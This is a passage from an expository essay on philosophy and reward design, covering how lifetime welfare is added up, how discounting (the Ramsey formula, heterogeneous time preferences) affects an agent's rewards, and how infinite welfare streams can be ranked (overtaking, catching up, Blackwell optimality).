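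Setting a neutral level n for adding a life can soften the repugnant conclusion across people. It doesn't help here because each option contains one life, so subtracting n from both leaves their order unchanged. The problem gets worse if being alive is good in itself. *The Neutrality of Life* quotes Thomas Nagel's claim that experience has positive value even apart from the good things in it. If that value were 1 a year, the excellent life would total 8,080, and 8,081 years of experience with nothing good in them would be better.

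Temkin concludes that adding up welfare is often deeply implausible even within a life. He suspects that Rawls's and Robert Nozick's emphasis on the separateness of individuals led many people to misdiagnose the problem with adding. Rawls's objection about compensation doesn't apply in McTaggart's case, because one person has all the gains and losses, but the result still seems wrong.

There are several ways to avoid the conclusion. One is to average welfare over a life's moments, but this also ranks one year at 100 above 80 years at 99. Bramble suggests that many extra moments of slight pleasure add little or nothing to a life, especially if they only repeat earlier pleasures. Anyone who accepts this has to decide whether repeated pains also stop counting. Kraut defends two orders of value, one incommensurably superior to the other. If Haydn's music and friendships belong to the higher order,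 no amount of mild pleasure can outweigh them.

McTaggart accepted the conclusion, and serious arguments support him. Our intuitions about a million years are unreliable. When we imagine such a life, we probably imagine being bored, even though every year in the example is assumed to be worth living. We may also doubt that someone would remain the same person in any important sense for so long.

An argument in small steps adds to the case. It starts with a life of 80 years at a yearly welfare of 100, and each step reduces yearly welfare by 1% and doubles the length of the life. Most people would prefer 160 years at 99 to the original life. After 917 steps, yearly welfare is below 0.01. Anyone who still prefers the original life must hold that at least one step makes the life worse, or that a series of improvements can lead to a worse life. A defender of two orders of value can reasonably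 answer that somewhere along the way the person loses a whole kind of good, such as music or friendship. But this answer requires a point at which a slight loss of quality outweighs any increase in length.

### What each view requires of a reward

Suppose an agent cares for one person throughout that person's life. If the default view is correct, the reward at each step can be the person's current welfare, and the undiscounted return will equal their lifetime welfare. The agent doesn't need to remember anything, but the designer has to set the zero point of the welfare scale correctly. If the agent received the raw ratings from the earlier example as rewards, it would prolong the person's life through the year rated 1.

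If the shape of a life matters, the agent needs some memory of the path so far, which the designer can add to its state. Write gₜ for welfare in period t and b for the weight given to improvement. From the second period onwards, the rewards could be:

| View | Reward in period t | What the agent has to remember |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | gₜ | Nothing |
| Sum plus a bonus for improvement | gₜ + b(gₜ − gₜ₋₁) | Welfare in the previous period |
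| Best period | The amount by which gₜ exceeds the previous best, or 0 if it doesn't | The highest welfare so far |
| Sum minus variance | gₜ minus the change in variance | The number of periods, the sum of welfare and the sum of its squares |

In the first period, the reward is simply g₁ on all four views.

To apply Velleman's view, the agent would need a record of events and some way to judge the story they form, because a few stored numbers wouldn't show whether a success came from earlier efforts or from luck. It might also have to wait decades to find out how much an early event contributed. Broome's suggestion about later success still adds up the welfare of moments, but it causes a similar delay, since the welfare of a year of work depends on whether the project eventually succeeds.

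If Bramble is right, people have no momentary welfare for a reward to measure, and the designer can score welfare only over the finished life. The reward is then zero at every step until the person dies. A hedonist who accepts Bramble's view could still assign part of the score as each pleasure or pain occurs. But if the value of a life depends on how an informed person would rank it as a whole, the designer may have no way to divide the score among the steps.

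## What does discounting do to each way of adding up?

The rewards considered so far have mostly counted welfare equally, whenever it occurs. Economists and engineers usually give later steps less weight, and they may mean any of three things by it:

- A weight on dates. Welfare in 2060 counts for less than the same welfare in 2030, whoever has it. Economists call this pure time preference.
- A weight on a person's own later years. Welfare at 70 adds less to the value of someone's life than the same welfare at 20.
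- A technical device. As *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) explains, a discount factor in reinforcement learning can also represent an unknown end to the run, and it reduces the errors and random variation that distant rewards bring into training.

A discount factor can represent uncertainty about when a run will end, without treating later welfare as less important. If a run continues after each step with probability γ, the reward k steps from now arrives with probability γᵏ, so the discounted return equals the expected undiscounted total. But the people an agent affects usually live on after its run ends, for example when an operator switches it off, and the return leaves out their later welfare. A factor chosen for stable training has a similar effect, because the agent learns to maximise the discounted score whatever the designer's reason for discounting.

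### The Ramsey formula

Economists also discount goods, such as food and bicycles, for a reason that has nothing to do with dates as such. People in the future will probably be richer, and an extra meal does less for a rich person than for a poor one. The Ramsey formula, named after the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey, combines this reason with pure time preference:

Discount rate on goods = ρ + ηg

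Here ρ is the rate of pure time preference, g (without subscripts) is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption falls as people consume more. If ρ is 1%, η is 1.5 and consumption grows by 2% a year, the discount rate on goods is 4%. Someone with no pure time preference would still discount goods at 3%.

Broome traces the formula to a theory of value. Suppose N(t) people are alive at time t, and each consumes c(t) and gets welfare v(c(t)) from it. The value of the world is then

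V = Σₜ γᵗ N(t) v(c(t))

If the people alive at t share one extra unit of goods, each gets 1/N(t) of it. Value rises by γᵗ × N(t) × v′(c(t)) / N(t) = γᵗ v′(c(t)), where v′ is the benefit of a little more consumption. γᵗ falls at the rate ρ and v′ falls at the rate ηg, so the value of a unit of goods falls at the rate ρ + ηg.

The function V expresses complete utilitarianism without γ, and what Broome calls discounted total complete utilitarianism with it. He concludes that economists who use the Ramsey formula have committed to a theory of population, probably without much thought, and that this theory excludes both average utilitarianism and a positive neutral level for adding a life. He has not proved that the formula can come only from this function, but he is fairly sure that no significantly different function would produce it.

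In *Discounting for climate change*, Greaves points out that the standard discussion takes the population as given. An economist can therefore use V without accepting it for comparisons between populations of different sizes. This is a fair defence for policies that don't affect who is born, but Broome expects climate change to affect the size of the population. Greaves adds that even a utilitarian would normally work out each person's lifetime welfare first. She defends starting with times on practical grounds, because economists rarely have the data to follow individuals from one time to another.

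### Discounting years or discounting lives

A date weight can apply to each year of welfare or to each life as a whole. Write sᵢ for the period in which person i is born and Wᵢ for that person's undiscounted lifetime welfare:

Discounting years: Σₜ γᵗ Σᵢ gᵢₜ

Discounting lives: Σᵢ γ^(sᵢ) Wᵢ

Discounting years gives a per-timestep order. An agent discounts this way when its reward is total current welfare and its discount factor is γ. Discounting lives gives a per-person order. Blackorby and colleagues do not endorse this order, but they show which assumptions lead to it, apart from a possible curve applied to Wᵢ. The most distinctive assumption is stationarity, which requires that the ranking of two outcomes stay the same when everyone's birth is delayed by the same number of periods in both.

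The two scores can disagree about whether a life is worth having. Suppose a person has a welfare of −1 in the first period and +1.5 in the second. The life is worth +0.5 to that person. Discounting lives shrinks this number but never changes its sign. Discounting years gives −1 + 1.5γ, measured from the person's birth:

| Discount factor | Score when years are discounted |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.50 |
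| 0.9 | +0.35 |
| 2/3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 |

For any discount factor below 2/3, an agent would get a higher return if this person never existed, although the life is good for the person and affects nobody else. The switch at 2/3 fits a general pattern. *Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026) explains that when an agent has finitely many states and actions, the discount factors from 0 up to 1 divide into finitely many intervals, within each of which the set of optimal policies stays the same. A small change in the discount factor therefore usually doesn't change what the agent should do, but near a threshold it can reverse a decision.

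Discounting years amounts to holding two views at once. Let δ be the factor for each period by which someone is born later, and β the factor for each further period of their own life:

Score = Σᵢ δ^(sᵢ) Σₐ βᵃ × (welfare of person i at age a)

A person born at s who has reached age a is living at time t = s + a. If δ and β both equal γ, the weight on that moment is γ^(s+a), or γᵗ, so the score is the same as the one that discounts years. A designer who sets δ and β equal has accepted that later people count for less and that later years add less to a life, at the same rate. With a factor of 0.97 a year, the 80th year of a life counts about 9% as much as the first.

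Someone who wants to discount lives but not the years within them would set β to 1. An agent with discount factor γ can do this if its reward multiplies each living person's welfare by γ^(−age), which cancels the discounting since that person's birth. The agent then needs data on everyone's age.

### Is it better to be born earlier?

Suppose a person could be born now or a generation later, with the same lifetime welfare either way and no effect on anyone else. The economist Tyler Cowen used a case like this to argue against discounting, and Broome notes that frozen embryos make it possible. Strong Pareto implies that the two outcomes are equally good, because the same people live in both and each is equally well off. But if we discount welfare by date and the life is good, the earlier birth is better.

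Broome doesn't find this argument very powerful, because it applies the Pareto principle to an unusual case, and anyone who favours discounting would probably be willing to make an exception for it. Blackorby and colleagues give a version that is harder to dismiss. If an earlier birth is better when welfare is equal, it must still be better when the person is slightly worse off. With a discount factor of 0.9, a life worth 10 that begins one period from now counts as 9, so it ranks below a life worth 9.5 that begins now, even though the earlier birth leaves one person worse off and nobody better off. A life of suffering worth −10 ranks higher if it is delayed by one period, because it then counts as −9.

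Blackorby and colleagues argue that their results don't require that a person could be born at an arbitrary date, because the variation in the length of a pregnancy is enough. If a child born at a different time would be a different person, they would replace strong Pareto with the principle that two outcomes are equally good if they contain the same list of lifetime welfare levels, even if those levels belong to different people. This principle also excludes date weights. So does their 1995 theorem about critical levels, and they present the exclusion of social discounting as a by-product of that theorem.

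### The case for favouring the near future

Most people think that parents may care more about their own children than about strangers. Perhaps a generation may likewise care more about its children and grandchildren than about people who will live centuries from now. In the talk *The Only Ethical Argument for Positive Delta?*, Mogensen credits this idea to economists including Kenneth Arrow and quotes Nicholas Stern's view that no other ethical argument for pure time preference has any traction. Mogensen's paper of nearly the same title calls the idea "discounting for kinship" and defends it against objections from Parfit. The paper then describes several apparent limitations, which Mogensen thinks largely disappear when the decision concerns the global community as a whole.

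Broome mainly objects that this kind of partiality changes as time passes. Suppose a policy gives 10 units of welfare to someone alive in 2020 and takes 15 from someone who will be born in 2023. In 2020, a government that gives unborn people a weight of 0.6 calculates 10 − 9 = +1 and adopts the policy. By 2023 the second person has been born and has full weight, so the government calculates 10 − 15 = −5. It could have predicted in 2020 that it would later judge the policy wrong.

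The government could avoid this by fixing the weights permanently, so that earlier lives always count for more. But then people in the past would count for more than people alive now, and Broome doubts that anyone would accept that. An agent with a constant discount factor doesn't have this trouble with its plans, because the relative weight of any two future dates stays the same as they approach. The conflict returns when someone evaluates the agent's past decisions.

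A different argument for discounting is that impartiality asks too much of us. An investment made today may benefit many generations, and if all of them count equally, utilitarianism may require the present generation to give up most of its income. Broome replies that strong priority for the worse off would also reduce this demand, since later generations will probably be richer. Blackorby and colleagues point out that discounting doesn't even reliably help the present generation. They compare two outcomes for three people born in successive periods, with a discount factor of 1/2:

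| Outcome | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Plain total | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 28 | 4 | 44 | 76 | 28 + 2 + 11 = 41 |
| Even | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 | 24 + 12 + 6 = 42 |

The plain total ranks the uneven outcome, in which person 1 has 28, above the even one, in which person 1 has only 24. Discounting reverses that ranking. To protect people alive today, Blackorby and colleagues would set a minimum for those people's welfare and leave the ranking of outcomes impartial. That seems better for an agent's objective too, since a designer can state the minimum openly instead of hoping that a discount factor will produce it.

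### A person's own later years

The argument from birth dates takes lifetime welfare as given, so it doesn't settle how someone should weigh the years of their own life. Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible* (2019) argues that discounting within a life is easier to defend. If welfare consists in getting what we prefer, and a person prefers to have good things sooner, that preference counts even if it has no further justification. This defense doesn't extend to discounting between generations, because there is no single person whose preference could support it.

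In *Rationality and Future Discounting*, Ahmed (2018) considers what he takes to be the best justification for discounting your own future, which is roughly that less of you will be around to enjoy it. Psychological connections such as shared memories and intentions weaken over the years. The standard version also gives weight to psychological continuity, a chain of overlapping connections that can last a whole lifetime. Ahmed argues that caring about both the connections and the continuity leads to preferences that others can exploit.

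Suppose continuity contributes a constant 0.5 to the weight of any future year, and connectedness contributes another 0.5 that halves each year. The weights are then 1 for this year and 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625 for the next three. A person choosing between 8 units in two years and 10 in three prefers the 10, because it is now worth 5.625 and the 8 is worth 5. Two years later, the same person prefers the 8, which is available immediately, because the 10 is still a year away and worth only 7.5. Someone who started with the 8 would therefore pay a trader a small fee to switch to the 10, and two years later pay another to switch back.

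Some philosophers think any bias towards one's near future is irrational. Others permit it, either always or only if it never causes reversals like this one. *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias* argues that anyone who permits the bias should also permit the kind that causes reversals. If so, an agent that serves one person faithfully may have to decide which of that person's conflicting preferences to follow.

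### When does the charge for a new life fall due?

Discounting causes a further problem when part of a life's value has no natual date. For example, the date given to the amount Broome subtracts for each new life affects a completed life's total only if we discount.

Take a life of four periods with a welfare of 1 in each, and a charge of 3 for creating it. Undiscounted, the life adds 4 − 3 = 1. With a factor of 0.8, its welfare comes to 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 = 2.952, and the score depends on when the charge falls:

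| Date of the charge | Discounted charge | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All at birth | 3 | −0.048 |
| Half in each of the first two periods | 1.5 + 1.2 = 2.7 | +0.252 |
| A quarter in each period | 2.214 | +0.738 |
| All in the last period | 3 × 0.512 = 1.536 | +1.416 |

If the alternative is to create nobody, which scores 0, an agent would reject this life under a charge at birth and choose it under any of the others. Broome has a reason to prefer the early dates, but it doesn't need to be strong enough to decide whether a life is worth creating unless there is a discount factor.

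A late charge also gives the agent a reason to delay death. Suppose the person could live for a fifth period with welfare x. The extra period adds 0.8⁴x, or about 0.41x, to the score and reduces the discounted charge from 1.536 to 1.229. The score therefore rises if x is above −0.75, so the agent would keep the person alive even if x is slightly negative and the period is bad for them.

On the technical reading of γ, 0.8 is the chance that humanity survives from one period to the next. The person's expected welfare is then 2.952, which is below the neutral level, so −0.048 is the right answer. Subtracting the neutral level at death should give the same result, because everybody dies at some point. Subtracting it in the fourth period gives the wrong result, because it misses anyone whom a catastrophe kills sooner.

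Discounting causes the same problem for other undated values. If an agent receives a single reward for a whole life when that life ends, as Bramble's view might require, discounting favours early deaths. At a factor of 0.8, a life worth 10 that ends in the fourth period scores 5.12, while a worse life worth 9 that ends in the third scores 5.76. Multiplying each reward by γ^(−age), as before, solves the problem in both cases. Each life then scores γ^(s)(W − n), regardless of when the charge or the reward is applied.

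### People who discount at different rates

So far, one discount factor has applied to everybody. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, asks what happens when an agent serves people or goals with different factors. His example is a procrastinator who can work or play each day. Play gives a reward of 0.5 with a factor of 0.5, and work gives 0.3 with a factor of 0.9. The procrastinator adds the two discounted totals:

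| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow onwards. But tomorrow the same calculation will again give one day of play followed by work. Someone who recalculates every morning will therefore play every day, which is the worst plan in the table.

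Pitis proves that no ordinary reward can avoid this problem in general. He assumes that each person's preferences, and the agent's, satisfy the standard axioms for choice under uncertainty, so that expected values can represent them. He also assumes consistent planning, which means that today's preferences about tomorrow's actions match tomorrow's preferences. Pareto indifference requires the agent to be indifferent between two options whenever everyone it serves is. Finally, the method must work for any combination of individual preferences and must give each person some influence. For two people, the proof goes as follows:

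1. Consistent planning implies that each person's value for a plan is the reward now plus a discount factor times the value of what follows. Call the two people's factors γ₁ and γ₂, and the agent's factor γ.
2. By Harsanyi's theorem, Pareto indifference implies that the agent's value is a weighted sum, w₁V₁ + w₂V₂, plus a constant. If the agent's preferences don't depend on the past, the weights are always the same.
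3. Take two plans that begin with the same action and then diverge. Let D₁ and D₂ be the differences in value between them for the two people, measured from the next step. The rewards for the shared action cancel out.
4. Discounting for each person and then combining gives a difference of w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂. Combining at the next step and then discounting for the agent gives γ(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂). Both describe the agent's preference today, so they must be equal.
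5. Choose two plans between which person 1 is indifferent and person 2 is not. Then D₁ = 0, and the equation reduces to γ₂ = γ. Two plans between which only person 2 is indifferent give γ₁ = γ. The two people must therefore have the same discount factor, which contradicts the assumption that they can differ.

The plans in the last step exist because a lottery between a plan someone likes more and one they like less can be exactly as good for them as a third plan.

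The assumption to give up is that the weights are fixed. If they can change over time, the equation in step 4 holds as long as each person's next weight is wᵢγᵢ/γ. The agent needs to store one extra number for each person or goal. This number starts at 1, and the agent multiplies it by γᵢ/γ at every step. With that number in the state, the reward is Markov again. If the procrastinator sets γ to 0.9, the weight on play falls to 0.56 after the first day. A second day of play followed by work is then worth 2.98, less than the 3.00 from starting work, so the procrastinator sticks to the plan.

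With this remedy, the agent can still judge each time separately. The sum of the people's discounted totals is Σₜ Σᵢ γᵢᵗ gᵢₜ, so each column of the grid still has its own value. But the formula for that value changes with the date, and a reward that depends only on current welfare cannot reflect that.

Pitis mentions that we could also avoid the problem if there were a correct rate of time preference, because we could then apply it to everybody, whatever rate they expressed. A complete utilitarian would do this with a discount factor of 1. Whether the theorem is a problem for an objective therefore depends on whether we should respect people's impatience or correct it.

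### Who decides in the long run?

Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, study how an agent can find the best plan in such cases. In their example, Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. They can expand it once, at a cost of $1 million each in a year without other earnings, and then earn $6 million each in every later year. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. Their formula gives these discounted totals, in millions:

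| When they expand | Alice | Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| After one year | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| After two years | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| After three years | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Alice wants to expand immediately and Bob never wants to expand, but the sum is highest if they wait two years. Even though Alice and Bob receive identical payments, an agent that looks only at the current state of the hotel cannot carry out this plan, because nothing about the hotel changes during the wait. Choosing at random each year with fixed probabilities can raise the expected sum to about 13.67, still below 14.11.

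Bahmani and colleagues show that the agent needs only a step counter for memory when each person's discount factor is constant. They also give an algorithm that finds the best plan in polynomial time, provided the factors aren't extremely close together. But deciding whether any memoryless policy reaches a given level of welfare is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P equals NP.

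After enough steps, the best plan always follows the preferences of the most patient person, and the others' preferences only break ties. By the tenth year, Bob's welfare gets about a thousandth of the weight of Alice's. Bob may still be there and care about that year as much as Alice does, but the agent applies the impatience he had at the start. A planner who thinks all of Bob's years matter equally would call this unfair to the older Bob.

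Pitis worries about a similar result when each time step represents a new generation, because perfectly consistent planning lets the first generation decide everything. He proposes "historical discounting", in which the agent gradually replaces old weights with the current generation's. In a variant of his example, preferences shift over ten steps towards valuing an occasional day of play. If the agent keeps 90% of the old weights at each step, it plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every tenth step. Its planning is slightly inconsistent, but the first generation gets 3.105 out of a possible 3.200, and later generations get a plan closer to what they want.

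No agreed method exists for choosing a discount rate. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026), a paper on automatic control systems that serve many people, still treats differences in time preference as an open problem and calls for a richer language of welfare to describe them.

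## How can endless streams of welfare be compared?

A stream is a sequence of values, one per time step. Adding up the values of an endless, undiscounted stream often gives no useful answer. A stream worth 1 at every step and a stream worth 2 at every step both add up to infinity, so they rank as equal by their sums, although the second is better at every step. The stream 1, −1, 1, −1, … has no sum, because its running total alternates between 1 and 0. The values can be any that an evaluator wants to combine, and whether they should belong to times or to people is a separate question.

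Discounting can keep the total finite, but Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, thinks this is a poor reason to discount, because discounting also changes how we rank finite futures. Even if the world is certain to end someday, the expected total can still be infinite. Suppose the yearly chance of extinction is constant but unknown, and equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1%. If the chance is h, humanity will last 1/h years on average. The average of 1/h is infinite, because 1/h grows so quickly as h approaches 0.

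### Comparing running totals

In 1928 Frank Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible". He avoided infinite totals by adding up how far each moment falls short of the best attainable level. Economists in the 1960s developed more general methods, which compare two streams without giving either of them a total. Write uₜ and vₜ for the values of the two streams at time t. Their running difference up to time T is

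D(T) = (u₁ − v₁) + (u₂ − v₂) + … + (u_T − v_T)

The main criteria are:

- Overtaking, which goes back to Carl Christian von Weizsäcker in 1965. Stream u is better than v if, from some time on, D(T) is always above 0.
- Catching up, from David Gale in 1967. Stream u is at least as good as v if, for any negative number, D(T) eventually stays above it. This allows D(T) to return to 0 for ever, or to approach 0 from below.
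- Long-run average. Divide each stream's running total by the number of steps and compare the limits.
- Averaged difference, which Arthur Veinott introduced in 1966. Take the average of D(1), D(2), …, D(T) and let T grow. Stream u is better if the limit is positive.
- Discounted limit. Discount both streams by the same factor γ, subtract one total from the other, and let γ approach 1. Stream u is better if the limit is positive. David Blackwell used this idea for decision problems in 1962, and Jonsson and Voorneveld (2018), in *The limit of discounted utilitarianism*, developed it into a criterion for welfare.

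The table applies them to four pairs of streams.

| | 2, 2, 2, 2, … against 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 9, 1, 1, 1, … against 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 1, 0, 1, 0, … against 0, 1, 0, 1, … | 1, 0, 1, 0, … against 0.3, 1, 0, 1, 0, … |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running difference | 1, 2, 3, 4, … | 8, 8, 8, 8, … | 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 0.7, −0.3, 0.7, −0.3, … |
| Overtaking | First | First | No ranking | No ranking |
| Catching up | First | First | First | No ranking |
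| Long-run average | First | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| Averaged difference | First | First, by 8 | First, by 1/2 | First, by 0.2 |
| Discounted limit | First | First, by 8 | First, by 1/2 | First, by 0.2 |

In the third pair, the running difference alternates between 1 and 0. It keeps returning to 0, so neither stream overtakes the other, but it never falls below 0, so the first stream is better under catching up. Both streams have a long-run average of 1/2. The running difference also averages 1/2, and the discounted difference, 1 − γ + γ² − γ³ + … = 1/(1 + γ), approaches 1/2 as γ approaches 1.

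Some of these verdicts depend on small details in the definitions. Jonsson and Voorneveld state von Weizsäcker's criterion with "at least as high" in place of "higher", and in that form it ranks 1, 0, 1, 0, … first. Overtaking can also rank one stream above another when their sums are equal. The streams 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … and 0, 1/2, 1/4, … both add up to 1, but the first always has the higher running total, so it overtakes the second. Catching up treats them as equally good.

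The long-run average is the crudest of the five. It stays the same when welfare changes at only finitely many steps, so a thousand years of misery at the start would not affect it. Researchers still study it, as in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* (2025).

### The price of a delay

Jonsson and Voorneveld defend the discounted limit with a compensation principle. Under this principle, a society that postpones a whole stream by one step should receive the stream's long-run average in return, if that average exists. For example, if 1, 0, 1, 0, … begins one step later, a value of 1/2 in the vacant first step makes up for the delay.

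A short argument supports this amount. Suppose that putting c in front of the stream a, b, a, b, … leaves it as good as before. If adding the same first entry to two streams never changes their ranking (the earlier stationarity condition), then putting c in front twice also leaves the stream as good as before. But c, c, a, b, a, b, … differs from a, b, a, b, … only in the first two steps, so 2c must equal a + b, and c is the average of a and b.

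Their main theorem combines this principle with Pareto over times and additivity. Pareto over times is the rule that a stream is better if it is better at some times and worse at none. Additivity is the rule that adding the same stream to both sides of a comparison doesn't change the ranking. Any ranking that satisfies all three principles must agree with the discounted limit whenever the difference between two streams eventually repeats or has a finite sum.

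The proof treats the running differences as a stream. For 1, 0, 1, 0, … against 0, 1, 0, 1, …, this stream is 1, 0, 1, 0, …. Subtracting a copy of it delayed by one step gives 1, −1, 1, −1, …, which is also the step-by-step difference between the two original streams. By additivity, comparing the original streams is therefore equivalent to comparing the stream of running differences with its delayed copy. Under the compensation principle, the delay makes that stream worse by its average, 1/2, so the first original stream is better.

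The discounted limit treats any two times equally, even though every discount factor γ below 1 favours earlier times. If we swap the values at steps 3 and 50, the discounted total changes, but the change shrinks to 0 as γ approaches 1. The criterion also ranks every pair of streams that overtaking or catching up can rank, though it sometimes ranks two streams as equal when those criteria rank one higher.

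The discounted limit cannot rank every pair of streams. Jonsson and Voorneveld take a stream of 0s and 1s in which the blocks of 0s run from step k! up to step 2k! (where k! is 1 × 2 × … × k), so the blocks get longer but also further apart. The long-run average of this stream never converges. If we delay the stream by one step and put a value between 3/4 and 1 in front, the discounted limit cannot rank the new stream against the original.

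### What no ranking can do

Anyone who thinks that 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, … are equally good, because each contains infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s in a different order, must give up either stationarity or Pareto over times. Suppose the two streams are equally good. By stationarity, they remain equally good when we put a 0 in front of each, so 0, 1, 0, 1, … is as good as 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …. Then 1, 0, 1, 0, … must also be as good as 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …. But these differ only at the first step, where the first stream has 1 and the second has 0, so Pareto over times implies that the first is better.

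The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinity in ethics* (2001) gives an example that doesn't need stationarity. The stream 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, … is at least as good as 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, … at every step and better at the second. But the first stream is also a rearrangement of the second, with every 0 moved two places later and the 1s filling the remaining places. A ranking that satisfies Pareto over times therefore cannot always count two streams as equally good when one rearranges infinitely many steps of the other.

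We could instead require only that swapping the values at two times makes no difference. All the criteria in the table satisfy this condition, and all except the long-run average also satisfy Pareto over times. But several results limit which rankings can have both properties.

The economist Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that such a ranking cannot be both complete and continuous. A ranking is continuous if sufficiently small changes at every step never reverse a strict preference. Basu and Mitra (2003), in *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with InterGenerational Equity*, proved that even without continuity, no function that assigns a number to each stream can satisfy both conditions.

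This holds even if every entry is 0 or 1, as the following argument shows:

1. List all the fractions between 0 and 1 in some order. For any cut-off r between 0 and 1, define a stream that has 1 at step n if the nth fraction is below r, and 0 otherwise.
2. Change one 0 in this stream to 1. By Pareto over times, the improved stream must get a higher number. Each cut-off therefore has its own gap on the number line, between the numbers for its original and improved streams.
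3. Take a higher cut-off s. Infinitely many fractions lie between r and s, so the stream for s has infinitely many 1s that the stream for r lacks. After at most one swap, the improved stream for r has 1s only where the stream for s has them. Its number is therefore no higher than the number for s, and the two gaps don't overlap.
4. Every gap contains a fraction, and gaps that don't overlap contain different ones. But there are more cut-offs than fractions, so the gaps cannot all exist.

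*On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* (Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero, 2007) shows that no numerical function can reproduce overtaking either.

Streams can be ranked without giving each one a number, and Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that there are rankings with both properties that are complete, meaning they compare every pair of streams. His proof starts with the comparisons settled by Pareto over times and swaps, then uses a general theorem that any such partial ranking can be extended to a complete one. That theorem relies on the axiom of choice, an assumption of set theory that lets mathematicians make infinitely many choices at once without a rule for making them.

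Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, showed that this reliance is unavoidable. The usual axioms of set theory, with a weaker form of the axiom of choice that is enough for almost all formal economics, neither prove nor disprove that a complete ranking of this kind exists. Even with the full axiom, nobody can define a ranking and prove that it is complete and has both properties. Lauwers (2010), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument.

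Zame also argued that a ranking that treats times equally cannot put one stream strictly above the other in almost any pair. This was wrong, though the error doesn't affect Zame's other theorems. In a 2025 correction, also titled *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, Greinecker and Nielsen slightly modify Svensson's construction to get a complete ranking that does so in almost every pair. But no one could program an agent to follow such a ranking.

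Ord's approach values each stream with a hyperreal number. The hyperreals extend the ordinary numbers with infinite and infinitely small ones. The stream 1, 1, 1, … gets an infinite value ω, the stream 2, 2, 2, … gets 2ω, and 0, 1, 1, 1, … gets ω − 1. This is compatible with Basu and Mitra's theorem because the values are not ordinary numbers. Unlike with overtaking, an evaluator can measure how much better one stream is than another.

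But some of the values depend on an arbitrary choice. To construct the hyperreals, mathematicians must decide, among other things, whether the odd or the even steps count as decisive. If the odd steps are decisive, 1, 0, 1, 0, … is better than 0, 1, 0, 1, … by 1. If the even steps are decisive, the two streams are equal. If we accept only the rankings that hold on every such choice, we get exactly the ranking by overtaking, with its gaps. Fixing one choice makes the ranking complete, but nobody can fully specify it.

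### Endless tasks for a learning agent

An agent needs to rank only the streams that its policies can produce, and in many problems these are much simpler than the streams in the impossibility proofs. Suppose the agent's problem has finitely many states and actions, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems* (Jonsson, 2017) explains that if the agent's policy also depends only on the current state, its expected rewards quickly settle into a repeating pattern. The averaged difference can rank any two streams of this kind.

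Researchers in reinforcement learning use three main standards for such problems when they don't want to commit to a discount factor. A policy's gain is its long-run average reward, and an average-optimal policy has the highest possible gain. A policy's bias is the total by which its rewards exceed its gain, averaged over time if the total oscillates. A bias-optimal policy has the highest bias among the policies with the highest gain, so it also does well before it settles into its long-run pattern. A Blackwell-optimal policy is optimal for every discount factor above some threshold below 1.

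Jonsson gives an example with three states, adapted from Eric Denardo and Bruce Miller. The agent makes a single choice between two routes into the same cycle. The first route gives rewards of 2, 0, 2, 0, … and the second gives c, 2, 0, 2, 0, …. The running difference is 2 − c after an odd number of steps and −c after an even number, so neither route overtakes the other if c is between 0 and 2. The choices for several values of c are:

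| Standard | c = 0.5 | c = 1 | c = 1.5 | c = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | No ranking | No ranking | No ranking | Second |
| Average reward | Tie | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| Bias | First | Tie | Second | Second |
| Blackwell | First | First | Second | Second |

An agent that maximises average reward may turn down a reward of 1,000, because one reward has no effect on an endless average. Bias is another form of the averaged difference, and by this measure the first route is ahead by 1 − c, so the routes tie when c = 1. The Blackwell standard breaks this tie in favour of the first route, because with a discount factor of γ that route is ahead by 2/(1 + γ) − c. When c = 1, this lead is positive for every γ below 1, although it shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1.

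Every finite problem has a Blackwell-optimal policy, which is also bias-optimal and average-optimal. The discount factors below 1 divide into finitely many intervals, each with a fixed optimal policy, because each policy's discounted value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, and two different functions of this kind can cross only finitely often. A policy that is optimal throughout the last interval is Blackwell-optimal. However, a finite problem may have no overtaking-optimal policy, as the example shows.

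Jonsson also proves that bias is hard to avoid in a criterion that is sensitive to every step. He considers criteria that satisfy Pareto over times, ignore swaps, are stationary and additive, and don't contradict a strict preference that holds for all sufficiently long finite versions of two streams. If such a criterion ranks a policy best among those that depend only on the current state, so does the averaged difference. If the criterion is also complete for these policies and satisfies a continuity condition, the two rankings are identical.

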